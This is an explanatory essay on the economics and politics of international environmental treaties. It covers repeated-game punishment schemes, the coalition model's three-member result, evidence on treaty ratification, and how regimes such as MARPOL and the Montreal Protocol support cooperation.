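For ten states with b = c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the largest sustainable abatement, out of the ideal 9, is as follows.

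| Chance of detection | One-year punishment | Two-year punishment | Permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 8.5 | 9 | 9 |
| One in two | 5.6 | 8.3 | 9 |
| One in five | 2.7 | 4.6 | 9 |

A one-year suspension can't quite sustain the full 9 units, because the defector saves 40.5 today and loses 40.5 a year later, when it counts for slightly less. Long punishments can make up for poor monitoring. If punishment is permanent, a one in nine chance of detection is enough to deter defection.

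States can also reduce the temptation to defect by building clean energy. A country with plenty of wind and solar power gains less from burning extra coal, so in Harstad's fuller model states need less patience to cooperate. If the best plan gets half of its emission cuts from clean energy and half from using less energy, the patience threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Impatient states may then do well to agree on more clean energy than they would otherwise want, because it makes their promises easier to keep. But if clean energy is cheap enough, the threat of punishment weakens, because countries that have built a lot of it would not raise their emissions much in response to a defector. Harstad finds that the best treaty for impatient states may then require them to build less.

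### Why states might not believe the threat

The condition δ ≥ 1/2 does not depend on the number of states. Two hundred states need no more patience than two, because the temptation and the punishment grow together as the group gets larger. This result is hard to reconcile with another part of the theory that Axelrod and Keohane drew on. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that only small groups could provide a public good voluntarily, and Keohane agreed that reciprocity works best among few states.

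Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, traced the conflict to the threat of permanent breakdown. If one of the ten states defects and the others carry out the threat, all ten, including the defector, get nothing instead of 40.5 a year. They would all gain by calling off the punishment and starting again, and diplomats who meet regularly can propose this, so a government that foresees it has little to fear from defecting.

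Subgame perfection does not rule the threat out, because it only requires that no state would gain by changing its plan while the others keep to theirs. A state that went back to abating alone would lose. The states have to change course together to gain, and the folk theorem does not account for this possibility. As Barrett put it, states in the theorem can begin cooperating once, in the first period, but are then arbitrarily forbidden to begin again.

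An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to cancel its punishments when the time came to carry them out. Barrett combined this condition with the usual requirement that no single state gain by departing from the plan. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a different branch of the theory, in which states bargain as one group over how to share the gains. In that branch, a treaty that includes every country emerges because any deviation is assumed to destroy the agreement completely. The paper also cautions that results from games of infinite duration may be hard to apply to relations between states.

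Two states can easily meet the stricter test. Barrett used a plan called Getting Even, under which a state cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other state. With the two-state payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose A pollutes once and then returns to the plan. B pollutes for one year while A abates alone, after which the two are even and both abate. B gets 5 that year but would get only 3 if it forgave A, so it has no reason to renegotiate. A does not retaliate when punished, so the plan also avoids the endless alternation that undermined Tit for Tat.

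The requirement assumes that states can restart cooperation quickly. If Fearon was right that governments hold out for better terms, a collapsed treaty might take years to replace, and the delay would punish the defector even if no one intended it to. According to the table above, losing two years of cooperation is enough to deter defection if detection is certain. Barrett's assumption is therefore most restrictive for treaties that governments could revive at once.

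### When three states are too many and 200 are few

Getting Even becomes less convincing as the number of states grows. Let each country's cut cost it k and bring g to every country, as in the ten-country example, where k = 4 and g = 1. After one of N countries has defected, it must cut alone for a year while the other N − 1 pollute. Each of those countries receives g, from the defector's single cut. If they forgave the defector and everybody cut, each would receive gN − k. They are willing to punish only if g is at least as large, which requires

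N ≤ (g + k)/g.

For the ten countries the limit is 5. Each of the nine would get 1 by punishing and 6 by forgiving, so they would forgive, and the threat of punishment fails. Barrett assumed that states observe every defection and hardly discount the future, so neither poor information nor impatience explains the result.

The limit varies a great deal with costs and benefits. In one of Barrett's examples, a cut costs 4 and brings 3 to each country, and at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. If three cooperated, each would get 5 a year, but the two punishers would get only 3 each while they punished. In another example, a cut costs 149 and brings 1 to each country, and the limit is 150 countries. With a cost of 199, it would be 200. Barrett also allowed cuts to be worth more to countries that were themselves cutting. If a cut costs 10 and is worth 3 to those countries but 2 to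 the others, the limit is (2 + 10)/3 = 4.

In the second example, each of the 150 countries gives up 149 to receive 150, so a worldwide agreement leaves each of them just 1 better off. In general, each country gains gN − k from full cooperation, and the condition requires this gain to be no larger than the benefit of a single country's cut. Nearly all the world's states can therefore sustain full cooperation only where it achieves little. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached a similar conclusion with two models, one of them a repeated game with renegotiation-proof agreements. In both, when many states shared the resource, treaties could improve little on what those states would have done anyway.

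The Montreal Protocol seems to contradict this, since nearly every country joined it and it has almost eliminated the chemicals it covers. Barrett argued that the ban was worth so much compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had adopted it. The ozone layer gained a great deal, but little of that gain depended on cooperation between these countries. The negotiators still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to states outside the treaty, so they used payments and trade restrictions. Barrett's explanation fits, but he offered it after the treaty had succeeded, and it depends on an estimate of what governments would have done without one.

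The countries in Barrett's model are also identical, can make only the whole cut or none of it, and can punish only by polluting. Barrett acknowledged having little to say about whether states could sustain partial cooperation. This omits most real agreements, and several replies to Barrett start from that omission.

### Letting only some states retaliate

If nine countries all retaliate against one, they do a great deal of damage. Froyn and Hovi proposed in 2008 that only a fixed number should retaliate, and Fujita and Takashima set out the conditions under which this works. In the ten-country example, the right number is four. After a defection, four chosen countries pollute for one year while the other six, including the defector, cut. The four punishers receive 6 each, the same as under full cooperation, so they gain nothing by forgiving. The defector received 9 instead of 6 when it defected,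 but receives 2 instead of 6 a year later, so it gains nothing by defecting if δ is at least 3/4. All ten countries can now sustain the full cut, twice as many as under Barrett's limit.

This plan requires better information than a general return to business as usual, because everyone must know which country defected. The countries must also agree in advance on who will punish. Bystanders suffer too, as each of the five drops from 6 to 2 for a year because of another country's offence.

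Barrett had considered partial punishment in an appendix to the 1998 paper and rejected it for that reason. Barrett required that none of the nine loyal countries want to renegotiate, but the bystanders would. Side payments make the problem worse because the punishers are indifferent between punishing and forgiving, so the bystanders could pay each of them a small sum to forgive and still be much better off. Barrett showed that if the loyal countries can compensate one another, partial punishment cannot raise the limit. Froyn and Hovi's result therefore depends on the assumption that a punishment stands unless everyone agrees to cancel it and that nobody can buy that agreement.

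Regional treaties also limit how many countries punish a defector. In a 2006 paper by Asheim, Froyn, Hovi and Menz, countries belong to one of two regions, each with its own treaty, and only members of the defector's treaty retaliate. If the ten countries are divided into two regions of five, a defector again faces four punishers while the five countries in the other region keep cutting emissions. Fujita and Takashima report that two treaties can support at least twice as many participants as one. The number is still limited, since two treaties would cover ten countries in a world of a hundred such countries. The regional arrangement has a practical advantage over Froyn and Hovi's because membership already determines who punishes, but it requires as much information and patience.

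Barrett returned to the problem in 2002 with what he called a consensus treaty, in which every country takes part but each cuts less. Under Fujita and Takashima's condition, all ten countries could take part if each made three-eighths of the full cut. After a defection, the offender would make the full cut for a year and the others would make only a quarter of the full cut. Each country would normally receive 2.25 a year instead of the 6 available from full cooperation. Barrett thus kept the stricter test by accepting smaller cuts. The treaty also works only if states are patient and can identify the defector.

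The models so far mostly assume that each unit of abatement costs the same. In 2009 Asheim and Holtsmark assumed, as Harstad does, that each additional unit costs more. They found that a limited group of punishers could support both full participation and the best level of abatement if δ was high enough. If states discount heavily or detect violations slowly, all countries can still take part, but each must abate less. Patience and monitoring therefore matter again, whereas in Barrett's 1998 model even perfect patience did not help. The Kyoto delays come from Fujita and Takashima's account of this work.

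### Making the defector catch up

All these punishments waste abatement. While they last, the world cuts emissions by less than it should, and that waste gives states something to gain by renegotiating. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, removed it by holding total abatement constant and changing only who must provide it. Under their rule, Linear Compensation, a country's duty next year is

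target + factor × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall).

Suppose ten countries each have a target of 10 units, the factor is 1.2, and one country delivers only 7. Its shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall across all ten is 0.3, so its duty next year is 10 + 1.2 × (3 − 0.3) = 13.24. The duty of each other country is 10 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 9.64, so the total is still 100. If everyone complies, all duties go back to 10 the year after.

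The nine loyal countries have no reason to forgive the shortfall, since they would each lose 0.36 units by doing so. No other plan can make everyone better off, because the total is already the best one. The defector has postponed 3 units and must now make up 3.24. If its δ is 0.9, that is equivalent to 2.92 units today. It has also lost 0.3 units, its tenth of the benefit from the missing 3 units, so its total loss is 3.22 units, more than the 3 it saved by delaying.

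If the country keeps delivering only 7 units, its duty rises to 16.7 in the third year and 20.5 in the fourth, while each other country's duty falls to 9.3 and then 8.8. The others reduce their abatement gradually, in proportion to the shortfall, and never need to threaten to stop abating permanently. Heitzig and colleagues proved that no country or group of countries can gain by departing from the rule, however often it does so. Small mistakes do not start feuds, because the next year's duties correct them.

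When countries have equal benefits, the treaty can offset impatience with a larger penalty. A factor of at least 1/δ is enough, so if δ is 0.5, a factor of 2 will do. The assumptions about information are more demanding. Every country's contribution becomes public after each period, and negotiators already know the best total and have agreed on how to divide it. Fearon thought the literature neglected the problem of bargaining over that division. Heitzig and colleagues also assumed that an extra unit of abatement costs the same everywhere, as it would in an efficient international market for emission permits.

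Heitzig and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that duties have no upper or lower bound. A country that refuses for long enough will eventually owe more than it could cut, while the others' duties fall below zero, which means emitting more than they would have without a treaty. The researchers acknowledged this difficulty. If emissions have a ceiling, the rule still works if the damage near the ceiling is enormous. Otherwise, its ability to deter large shortfalls depends on costs, benefits and δ, as in the other models.

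Heitzig and colleagues also used the rule to criticise Kyoto, which required a country that missed its limit to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. Because Kyoto did not reduce other countries' duties in return, total emission cuts would have exceeded the efficient amount, and every party would have had a reason to let the offender off. A country that never made up its shortfall would have faced no further consequence. The researchers suggested keeping the basic idea but lowering other countries' duties to match, and setting the factor according to actual costs and discount rates.

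### Gases that accumulate

The repeated games above start afresh every year, but carbon dioxide stays in the air. In *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*, Mason, Polasky and Tarui (2016) built a model in which emissions accumulate, damage rises faster as the concentration grows, and each country sees what all the others have emitted. Their punishment resembles the one just described, but it does not vary with the size of the offence. For a set time, one year in most of their simulations, the defector emits much less than usual and the others emit more, so that the total stays efficient. The hardest condition to meet was that the defector be willing to accept its punishment. If the penalty is too mild, countries cheat at the start, but if it is too harsh, a country that has cheated once would rather cheat again than submit.

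In this model, greater patience can make cooperation harder. More patient countries want a lower concentration of greenhouse gases, so the efficient plan requires deeper cuts, which make cheating more profitable. For some estimates of climate damage, cooperation failed both when δ was below 0.96 and when it was close to 1. This weakens the case for simply lengthening the shadow of the future, because the folk theorem's result that enough patience makes cooperation possible holds for games that repeat unchanged. Mason and colleagues also found cases in which countries could sustain the treaty only once the concentration of greenhouse gases had risen far enough.

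In *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, Mohr (2014) finds that uncertainty can help sustain cooperation in renegotiation-proof treaties. Countries that do not know how much they will benefit from abatement expect to lose more from being punished, so they will cooperate over a wider range of discount factors. Research that reduces the uncertainty tends to make full cooperation harder to sustain. A concern for fairness and for the common good also widens the range, because defectors then lose more from being punished.

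The number of countries matters again once Mason and colleagues use figures from climate economics. With the values they chose, no more than eight identical countries could sustain the efficient path. They noted that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States produced nearly 70% of the world's carbon dioxide. Counting the EU as one, these six emitters are within the limit, but they differ greatly, whereas the simulated countries were identical. Mason and colleagues also tried one example with four unequal countries that could pay one another. The treaty held at a discount rate of 2.5% a year, but at 10% two of the four no longer gained from it.

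## How many states join a treaty

A state that wants others to pay for a cleaner atmosphere can refuse to join a treaty instead of joining and cheating. A government decides whether to join once, usually before the costly work begins, but it decides whether to comply every year. Harstad argues that compliance is harder to secure than participation. Members know from the start if a state stays out, so they can plan smaller cuts of their own. But if a member cheats, the others make their full cuts until they notice, and the cheat gains in the meantime.

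This reasoning suggests that treaties will have many members, some of which do not comply. But in the standard economic model of participation, at most three states join.

### The three-member result

The model has two stages. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose how much to abate to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Economists adapted the model from the study of cartels, where a firm gains if its rivals restrict output to keep prices high, and gains more if it does not restrict its own. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

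The payoffs are those of the abatement game in the previous section, where abating x units costs a state bx²/2 and each unit is worth c to every other state. The best amount for a treaty's m members is again x = (m − 1)c/b each, and outsiders stay at business as usual. A member therefore receives

c(m − 1)x − bx²/2 = (m − 1)²c²/2b.

If it leaves, the remaining m − 1 members each abate (m − 2)c/b. The state that left pays nothing and receives

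(m − 1)(m − 2)c²/b.

Staying is at least as good as leaving if (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, that is, if m ≤ 3. With b = c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

A state that leaves saves the whole cost of its own abatement, but each remaining member responds by abating one unit less. With three members, a state that leaves saves 2 and loses 2, so it is indifferent between staying and leaving. With four, it saves 4.5 and loses 3. The saving grows with the square of the number of other members, while the loss grows only in proportion to that number.

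In a world of ten such states, three would join and abate 2 units each, for a total of 6 units instead of the ideal 90. Each member would get a payoff of 2 and each outsider 6, whereas each of the ten states would get 40.5 if together they abated the ideal amount.

The result does not depend on b or c, because both payoffs are c²/b multiplied by a number that depends only on m. If the harm from emissions doubles, members abate twice as much and each unit of abatement is worth twice as much, so the payoffs from staying and from leaving both quadruple. A fourth member therefore would not join even if emissions did more harm or abatement cost less.

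The number of states that join depends on the shape of the cost curve. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, let costs rise with a power of abatement other than the square. If costs rise more steeply than the square, only two states join. As the power falls towards one, where costs are proportional to abatement, membership rises towards all the states in the world, but most of that rise comes when the power is already very close to one. Their formula allows five members at a power of 1.1 and 22 at 1.01.

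They also consider a version in which each country makes either its full cut or none. The treaty then attracts just enough members for their combined cuts to repay each member's cost. In the earlier ten-country example, where a cut costs 4 and brings 1 to each country, four would join, and if one left, the other three would abandon their cuts. If each cut brought 2 to each country, only two would join. Some economists have concluded from such examples that states cooperate least when they have the most to gain. Karp and Sakamoto reject this as a general rule because it depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses.

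The other important assumption is that when a state leaves, the remaining members carry on with only slightly smaller cuts. In the previous section's punishment model, one defection ended all cooperation, and that threat could hold any number of patient states together. The American departure from the Paris Agreement so far looks more like the case assumed here, since no other party had followed by the time it took effect.

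### The paradox of international agreements

Most of the best-known environmental treaties have far more than three members. The table gives the number of parties on 30 April 2026 from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The figures for the climate convention and the Montreal Protocol come instead from the United Nations' status pages for those treaties, *Convention-cadre des Nations Unies sur les changements climatiques* and *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*.

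| Treaty | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ozone-depleting chemicals | 198 |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) | Climate | 198 |
| Convention to Combat Desertification (1994) | Dryland degradation | 197 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Species and habitats | 196 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Climate | 194 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Climate | 192 |
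| Basel Convention (1989) | Trade in hazardous waste | 191 |
| Stockholm Convention (2001) | Long-lasting toxic chemicals | 186 |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (2016) | Hydrofluorocarbons | 173 |
| Cartagena Protocol (2000) | Genetically modified organisms | 173 |
| Rotterdam Convention (1998) | Trade in hazardous chemicals | 168 |

The coalition model predicts fewer members than many treaties actually have, a gap that the economists Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman called the paradox of international agreements in 2005. Part of the gap arises because depositaries count parties that accept no limits. Kyoto has 192 parties, but only 37 countries took on limits. The model is about states that make deep cuts, so a treaty contradicts the model only if it has many members and makes them do much more than they would have done anyway.

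*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2023), a survey of the statistical literature, points out that the strictness of treaties is hard to compare, so it is often unclear whether members abate more than they would have without a treaty. The few studies that tried to find out disagree. Thirty-seven members is still many more than three, however, and theorists have proposed several changes to the model that allow larger treaties.

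### Asking less of each member

A treaty can attract more members by demanding less. Suppose that when members set their cuts, they count a gain to another member as worth only a fraction w of a gain to themselves. At w = 1 they choose the best amount for the group, and at w = 0 they do nothing beyond business as usual. Each member now abates w(m − 1)c/b. Comparing the payoffs from staying and leaving again gives

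m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

In "Modesty May Pay!" (2008), Michael Finus and Stefan Maus found that the limit is still three at w = 1 but rises to 21 at w = 0.1.

A larger treaty leaves its members better off, but it is shallow. At the limit, w(m − 1) equals 2, so with b = c = 1 each member abates 2 units however many members there are. Twenty-one members abate 42 units in total, compared with 6 in the three-member treaty, and each gets 38 instead of 2. If each abated 20 units, the best amount for the group, each would get 200. A treaty with 198 members would need a w of about 0.01, and each member would make about 1% of the ideal cut.

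Harstad uses this result to compare Kyoto with Paris. Kyoto's negotiators bargained over one another's limits, whereas under Paris each government writes its own pledge. A government may still pledge slightly more than it would like, to reduce the risk that others will reject the treaty or fail to carry it out. This puts w above zero, but probably below its value at Kyoto. Shallow promises are also easier to keep. The compliance condition from the punishment model becomes w ≤ 2δ, so at w = 0.1 a discount factor δ of 0.05 is enough.

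A modest treaty is a mistake if few other countries are worth attracting, or if many would have joined a demanding one anyway, because members then cut less and the treaty gains little in return. Harstad thinks the 1990s were closer to this situation. By the 2010s, emerging economies had become important potential members, and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted a treaty like it. The account fits the history, but nobody can observe w directly, and with only two main climate treaties to explain, it is easy to find values of w that fit.

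### Making it costlier to stay out

Other changes to the model allow treaties that are both large and deep. Each makes a state lose more by staying out, and each depends on assumptions about how the other states would respond.

One possibility is that governments foresee further departures. In the basic model, a state that leaves a treaty of five expects the other four to carry on. But a treaty of four is unstable, so one more member would leave, and only the remaining three would stay. A farsighted state therefore stays in the treaty of five, where it gets 8, because it would get only 6 outside a treaty of three. Treaties of six and seven fail because their members get only 12.5 and 18 respectively, while a state that left would get 20 outside a stable treaty of five. A treaty of eight is stable because each member gets 24.5. In 2001, Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, who also let departing states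 form smaller treaties of their own, found that the next stable sizes were 13 and 20.

Members of these treaties still abate the amount that is best for them as a group. If eight of ten states joined, they would achieve 56 of the ideal 90 units of abatement. But the reasoning assumes that governments can foresee a whole chain of departures and that a state cannot rejoin after leaving. If it could, other states might wait for it to return instead of leaving too.

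In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) model, members choose how long their agreement lasts. A country that has built a lot of wind power can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to cut more in the next negotiation. Governments that expect this invest too little in clean energy when a negotiation is near, which economists call a hold-up problem. A long agreement postpones the problem by delaying the next negotiation.

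If one expected member stays out, the others may sign for only one period, hoping that it will join next time. Until then they all invest little because another negotiation is close, and the higher emissions that follow harm the absent state. Staying out is therefore worse for that state than in the basic model. If every expected member joins, they sign a long agreement, and the hold-up problem doesn't reduce their investment.

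The number of states a treaty can attract depends on how steeply the net cost of clean energy rises compared with the cost of using less energy. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, Battaglini and Harstad's conditions allow 21 members if both costs rise equally steeply, but only four if the cost of clean energy rises twice as steeply. Members must also be willing to wait for an absentee to join, and in a very large treaty one more member may not be worth the delay.

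The mechanism implies, oddly, that if a treaty regulated investment as well as emissions, there would be no hold-up problem and the limit would return to three members. Harstad notes that climate treaties do leave investment to governments, although governments may have many other reasons for that. When Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach (2023) changed the timing of investment so that even short agreements caused no hold-up, the treaty became small again. The model also assumes that members comply for as long as they promised, which Canada did not do under Kyoto.

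A minimum participation rule is simpler. The treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. If ten states require all ten to join, each gets 40.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so all of them join and make the full cut. But if one refuses anyway, the other nine have a strong reason to drop the rule, because they could get 32 each from a treaty of their own. The state that refused would then get 72. Barrett's objection to permanent punishment therefore applies here too. A lower threshold leaves states free to stay out once enough others have ratified.

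Some evidence suggests that participation thresholds encourage states to join treaties. In a study of 55 agreements, which Bellelli and colleagues summarise, Leinaweaver (2012) found that treaties with precise targets and participation thresholds tended to attract more ratifications. But negotiators may write such rules into treaties they already expect to be popular, so the correlation does not prove that the rules lead more states to join.

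Karp and Sakamoto's model has no sanctions, side payments or long commitments. Any member can end the treaty and reopen negotiations, which then produce either a small treaty or a large one, and states can't be sure which of them will join. Members of a small treaty gain so little that they soon reopen negotiations, hoping for a better treaty or a chance to free ride on one. Members of a large treaty may keep it because the next round could fail.

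This requires what the two economists call sober optimism. If governments were sure that another large treaty would soon follow, they would break up the present one in the hope of staying out of its successor. If they thought success almost impossible, they would settle for a mediocre treaty. Patient states with moderate expectations can reach a large and deep treaty after several failures. But many different expectations are consistent with the same costs and benefits, so the model has much the same weakness as the folk theorem. It shows how a large treaty could last but cannot predict whether states will reach one.

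### Who ratifies, and when

The largest data set on ratification covers 263 agreements and 198 countries between 1950 and 2017, according to Durham University (2023). Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, used it to identify which countries could have joined each agreement. Earlier large studies had treated every country as a possible member of every treaty, so Bolivia would count as having failed to ratify an agreement on the Baltic Sea. This makes regional agreements look less popular than they are. After correcting for it, Bellelli and colleagues found that countries were two and a half times as likely to ratify a regional agreement as a global one.

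The coalition model offers one explanation. Three separate treaties with three members each can all be stable, because one group's actions don't change the incentives in the others. Ten states would then abate 18 units instead of the 6 under a single treaty. Bellelli and colleagues therefore recommend regional agreements to raise participation. But regional agreements often deal with different problems from global ones, such as a shared sea, and involve countries that already have close ties. So the difference in ratification does not show how many states would join if negotiators split a global climate treaty into regional ones.

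Treaty content also matters. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues coded the texts of 211 global treaties and counted the ratifications each had received by 2006, allowing for how long the treaty had been open. Treaties with specific quantitative targets had 30% fewer ratifications than others, and treaties on global public goods had 45% fewer. Both findings fit the theory of free riding. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications.

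Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference to how many states joined. Strong provisions might still deter states, but Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had any. They acknowledge that most may be little more than nominal, and a government has no reason to avoid a treaty over a penalty it never expects to face.

Their largest estimate is for assistance to developing countries. Treaties that offered it had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as treaties that did not. Aid alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Treaties that offered it may also differ in ways that yes-or-no coding misses, such as how hard their sponsors worked to make them universal. The model also predicted only 118 ratifications for the climate convention, which had 170 in the data, and 64 for Kyoto, which had 109, so something besides the design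 features in the model drew states into the climate treaties.

The coalition model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but ratification also depends on domestic politics. According to the Bellelli survey, studies repeatedly find that democracies ratify more readily. Countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority are less likely to ratify. A study of 41 global agreements from 1976 to 1999 found that developing countries tend to ratify shortly before elections and developed countries soon after them. High-income countries have ratified 57% of the treaties open to them, compared with 36% for the least developed countries.

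Bellelli and colleagues found that environmental lobbying raised participation, while industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect. They suggest that firms prefer to fight over how governments implement a treaty, so industrial lobbying could reduce compliance or depth without changing the number of members.

The most direct challenge to the coalition model is evidence that states are more likely to join a treaty when others do. In the model, a state has less reason to join as the treaty grows, and once three have joined, no other state wants to. The survey by Bellelli and colleagues, however, reports that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80% if all its neighbours ratify. Some of this may be because neighbours often face the same pollution at the same time, although many studies try to reduce this problem by using only earlier ratifications to predict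 later ones.

States also follow the countries they depend on. The European Union supported the Cartagena Protocol and the United States opposed it. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013) found that other countries tended to side with whichever of the two they relied on more for trade or diplomacy. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sauquet (2014) found that governments responded to their trade partners and their partners in green investment projects, but not significantly to their neighbours. The result for neighbours makes sense because greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they are emitted.

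Durham University reports that states are most likely to ratify an agreement in the first three years after it is made, and that the chance falls quickly after five. If other states follow the large ones, a major power that waits may also reduce the number of other states that join.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Other countries' membership can make a government join sooner, because membership becomes more valuable, or later, because it can free ride on the members. Wagner estimated which effect was stronger from the dates when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to the Bellelli survey, other countries' ratifications sped up ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days. Trade relationships had the strongest effect, reducing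 the time to ratification by 11%. The protocol banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries had fewer trading partners for the chemicals as membership grew.

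## What institutions add to reciprocity

To respond to a defection, states need an agreed idea of what counts as one, evidence of who committed it, and someone willing to act. Axelrod and Keohane thought that international regimes could provide all three. They conceded that regimes almost never have the power to enforce rules, so enforcement still depends on what governments do to one another. A regime can make those responses easier to organise and better targeted. They wrote that regimes "reinforce and institutionalize" reciprocity rather than replace it.

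### How a regime helps states reciprocate

A regime can set a standard that separates compliance from violation. The Montreal Protocol lists the chemicals it controls and gives a timetable for each, so a government that allows production after the deadline can't plausibly claim to have complied. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can set itself an easy target and meet it, which leaves the others with no clear violation to respond to. Clear standards also help to stop feuds, because the other parties can tell a defection from retaliation for one.

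Institutions also provide information, which Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, gave as one reason governments want regimes. In Harstad's model with one-year punishments, states that are certain to notice a violation can sustain about three times as much abatement as states with a one in five chance of noticing.

However, many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor compliance, as Dai pointed out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002). Only three of nine environmental regimes that Jesse Ausubel and David Victor surveyed in 1992 required formal reporting. Dai argues that states build central monitoring only where they need it. An exporter that runs into an illegal trade barrier notices at once and complains to its own government, which usually wants to help, so the treaty organisation doesn't need to look for violations. Relying on such complaints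 works badly for a shared atmosphere, because people harmed by a warmer climate or a thinner ozone layer can't tell from the harm who caused it.

Axelrod and Keohane also thought that regimes make a good reputation easier to acquire and more useful. Once a regime has defined what reciprocity requires, governments can see which others practise it and will more readily make agreements with them. This effect is hard to measure and probably weaker than it sounds. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so breaking an environmental promise may do little harm to its standing as a military ally or a borrower.

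Regimes also make bargaining easier. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that once governments have set up a forum, a staff and a set of principles, each further agreement is easier to reach. Parties to the ozone treaty, for example, can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a decision that binds all of them, without a new round of ratifications. They need an amendment, which each state must ratify, only when they add new chemicals.

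A regime may also assign responsibility for imposing sanctions, so that governments do not all leave it to one another. Under world trade rules, a state injured by a violation brings the complaint. If it wins and the offender does not comply, the injured state may retaliate. The limited punishment modelled in an earlier section, where four countries retaliate while the rest keep cutting emissions, requires a similar rule for choosing the four.

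Finally, institutions can divide a large group into smaller ones. The bankers Lipson describes did this when they rescheduled the debts of poor countries. Suppose 20 large banks each have ties to 25 different small ones. Each large bank then has to watch the 19 other large banks and its own 25 small ones, instead of all 519 other banks, and a small bank that holds out can expect trouble from a large bank it depends on. An environmental treaty can do something similar by having regional groups supervise their own members, but governments have no equivalent of a large bank's power over a small one.

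Axelrod and Keohane described building institutions as a process of trial and error and listed the ways it fails. The most important is that the effort may never produce a working institution. Conferences on arms control and international law did little to change world politics before 1914, and the monetary conference at Genoa in 1922 did not repair the shaky finances of that decade. Other agreements take effect but defeat their own purpose. Successful agreements may decay as governments find loopholes. After the GATT brought tariffs down, for example, governments turned to other trade barriers. Events elsewhere can also make an arrangement obsolete. The system for handling sovereign debt could not cope in 1982, when many debtors became unable to pay at the same time.

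Similar failures have occurred in environmental politics, although the essay took none of these examples from there. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much that some factories appear to have made more HFC-23 to destroy it.

### Concern, contracts and capacity

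Keohane applied the argument to environmental politics in *Institutions for the Earth* (1993), which he edited with Peter Haas and Marc Levy. Its seven case studies include the ozone layer, acid rain in Europe, pollution of the Baltic and North Seas, fisheries, and oil pollution from tankers. The editors asked how institutions without enforcement powers could improve the environment. They answered that three conditions have to hold, and that an institution can strengthen each of them.

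Governments must first be concerned enough to spend money on the problem. Institutions can raise concern by publishing scientific findings or by embarrassing governments that lag behind. In the European acid rain talks, governments that promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% formed a well-publicised club, and those that stayed out had to explain why at home.

The second condition is a hospitable contractual environment, meaning that states can make credible agreements and keep them without excessive cost or fear of cheating. Axelrod and Keohane's 1985 argument concerns this condition, which includes monitoring, regular meetings and clear rules.

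The last condition is capacity. To do what it has promised, a government needs officials, laboratories, inspectors and enough authority over its own industries. Retaliation won't make a state regulate factories it can't find. Institutions can help with training and, as in the ozone treaty, with money.

Two of the three conditions concern what happens inside states, which the repeated game treats as single players. The editors also found that domestic environmental pressure in the major industrial democracies affected policy more than the decision rules of the international institutions did. This was a considerable concession from Keohane, who had co-written the 1985 essay. It also makes the influence of institutions harder to establish, because a concerned public will push its government both to strengthen a treaty and to cut pollution, so the two would occur together even if the treaty had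 no effect.

### Oil from tankers

Ronald Mitchell, who wrote the 1993 book's tanker chapter, *Intentional oil pollution of the oceans*, later avoided part of this difficulty by comparing two rules within the same regime. Both applied to the same countries and industry, but tanker owners obeyed one much more than the other.

The pollution came from routine practice. Mitchell (1995) explained in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that after delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. About 0.4% of the cargo still clung to the tank walls and mixed with the water, which the captain pumped overboard before the next port. An average tanker discharged 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, and the fleet discharged a million tons or more a year. This was twice as much as accidents put into the sea,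 though only about a quarter of oil pollution from all sources.

Governments first tried to limit the discharges. MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, sets three limits. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a discharge may leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere a tanker may release no more than 60 litres per mile. Over a ballast voyage it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, or 1/30,000 for newer ships, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003). For the average tanker just described, the 1/15,000 limit is a little under seven tons instead of 400.

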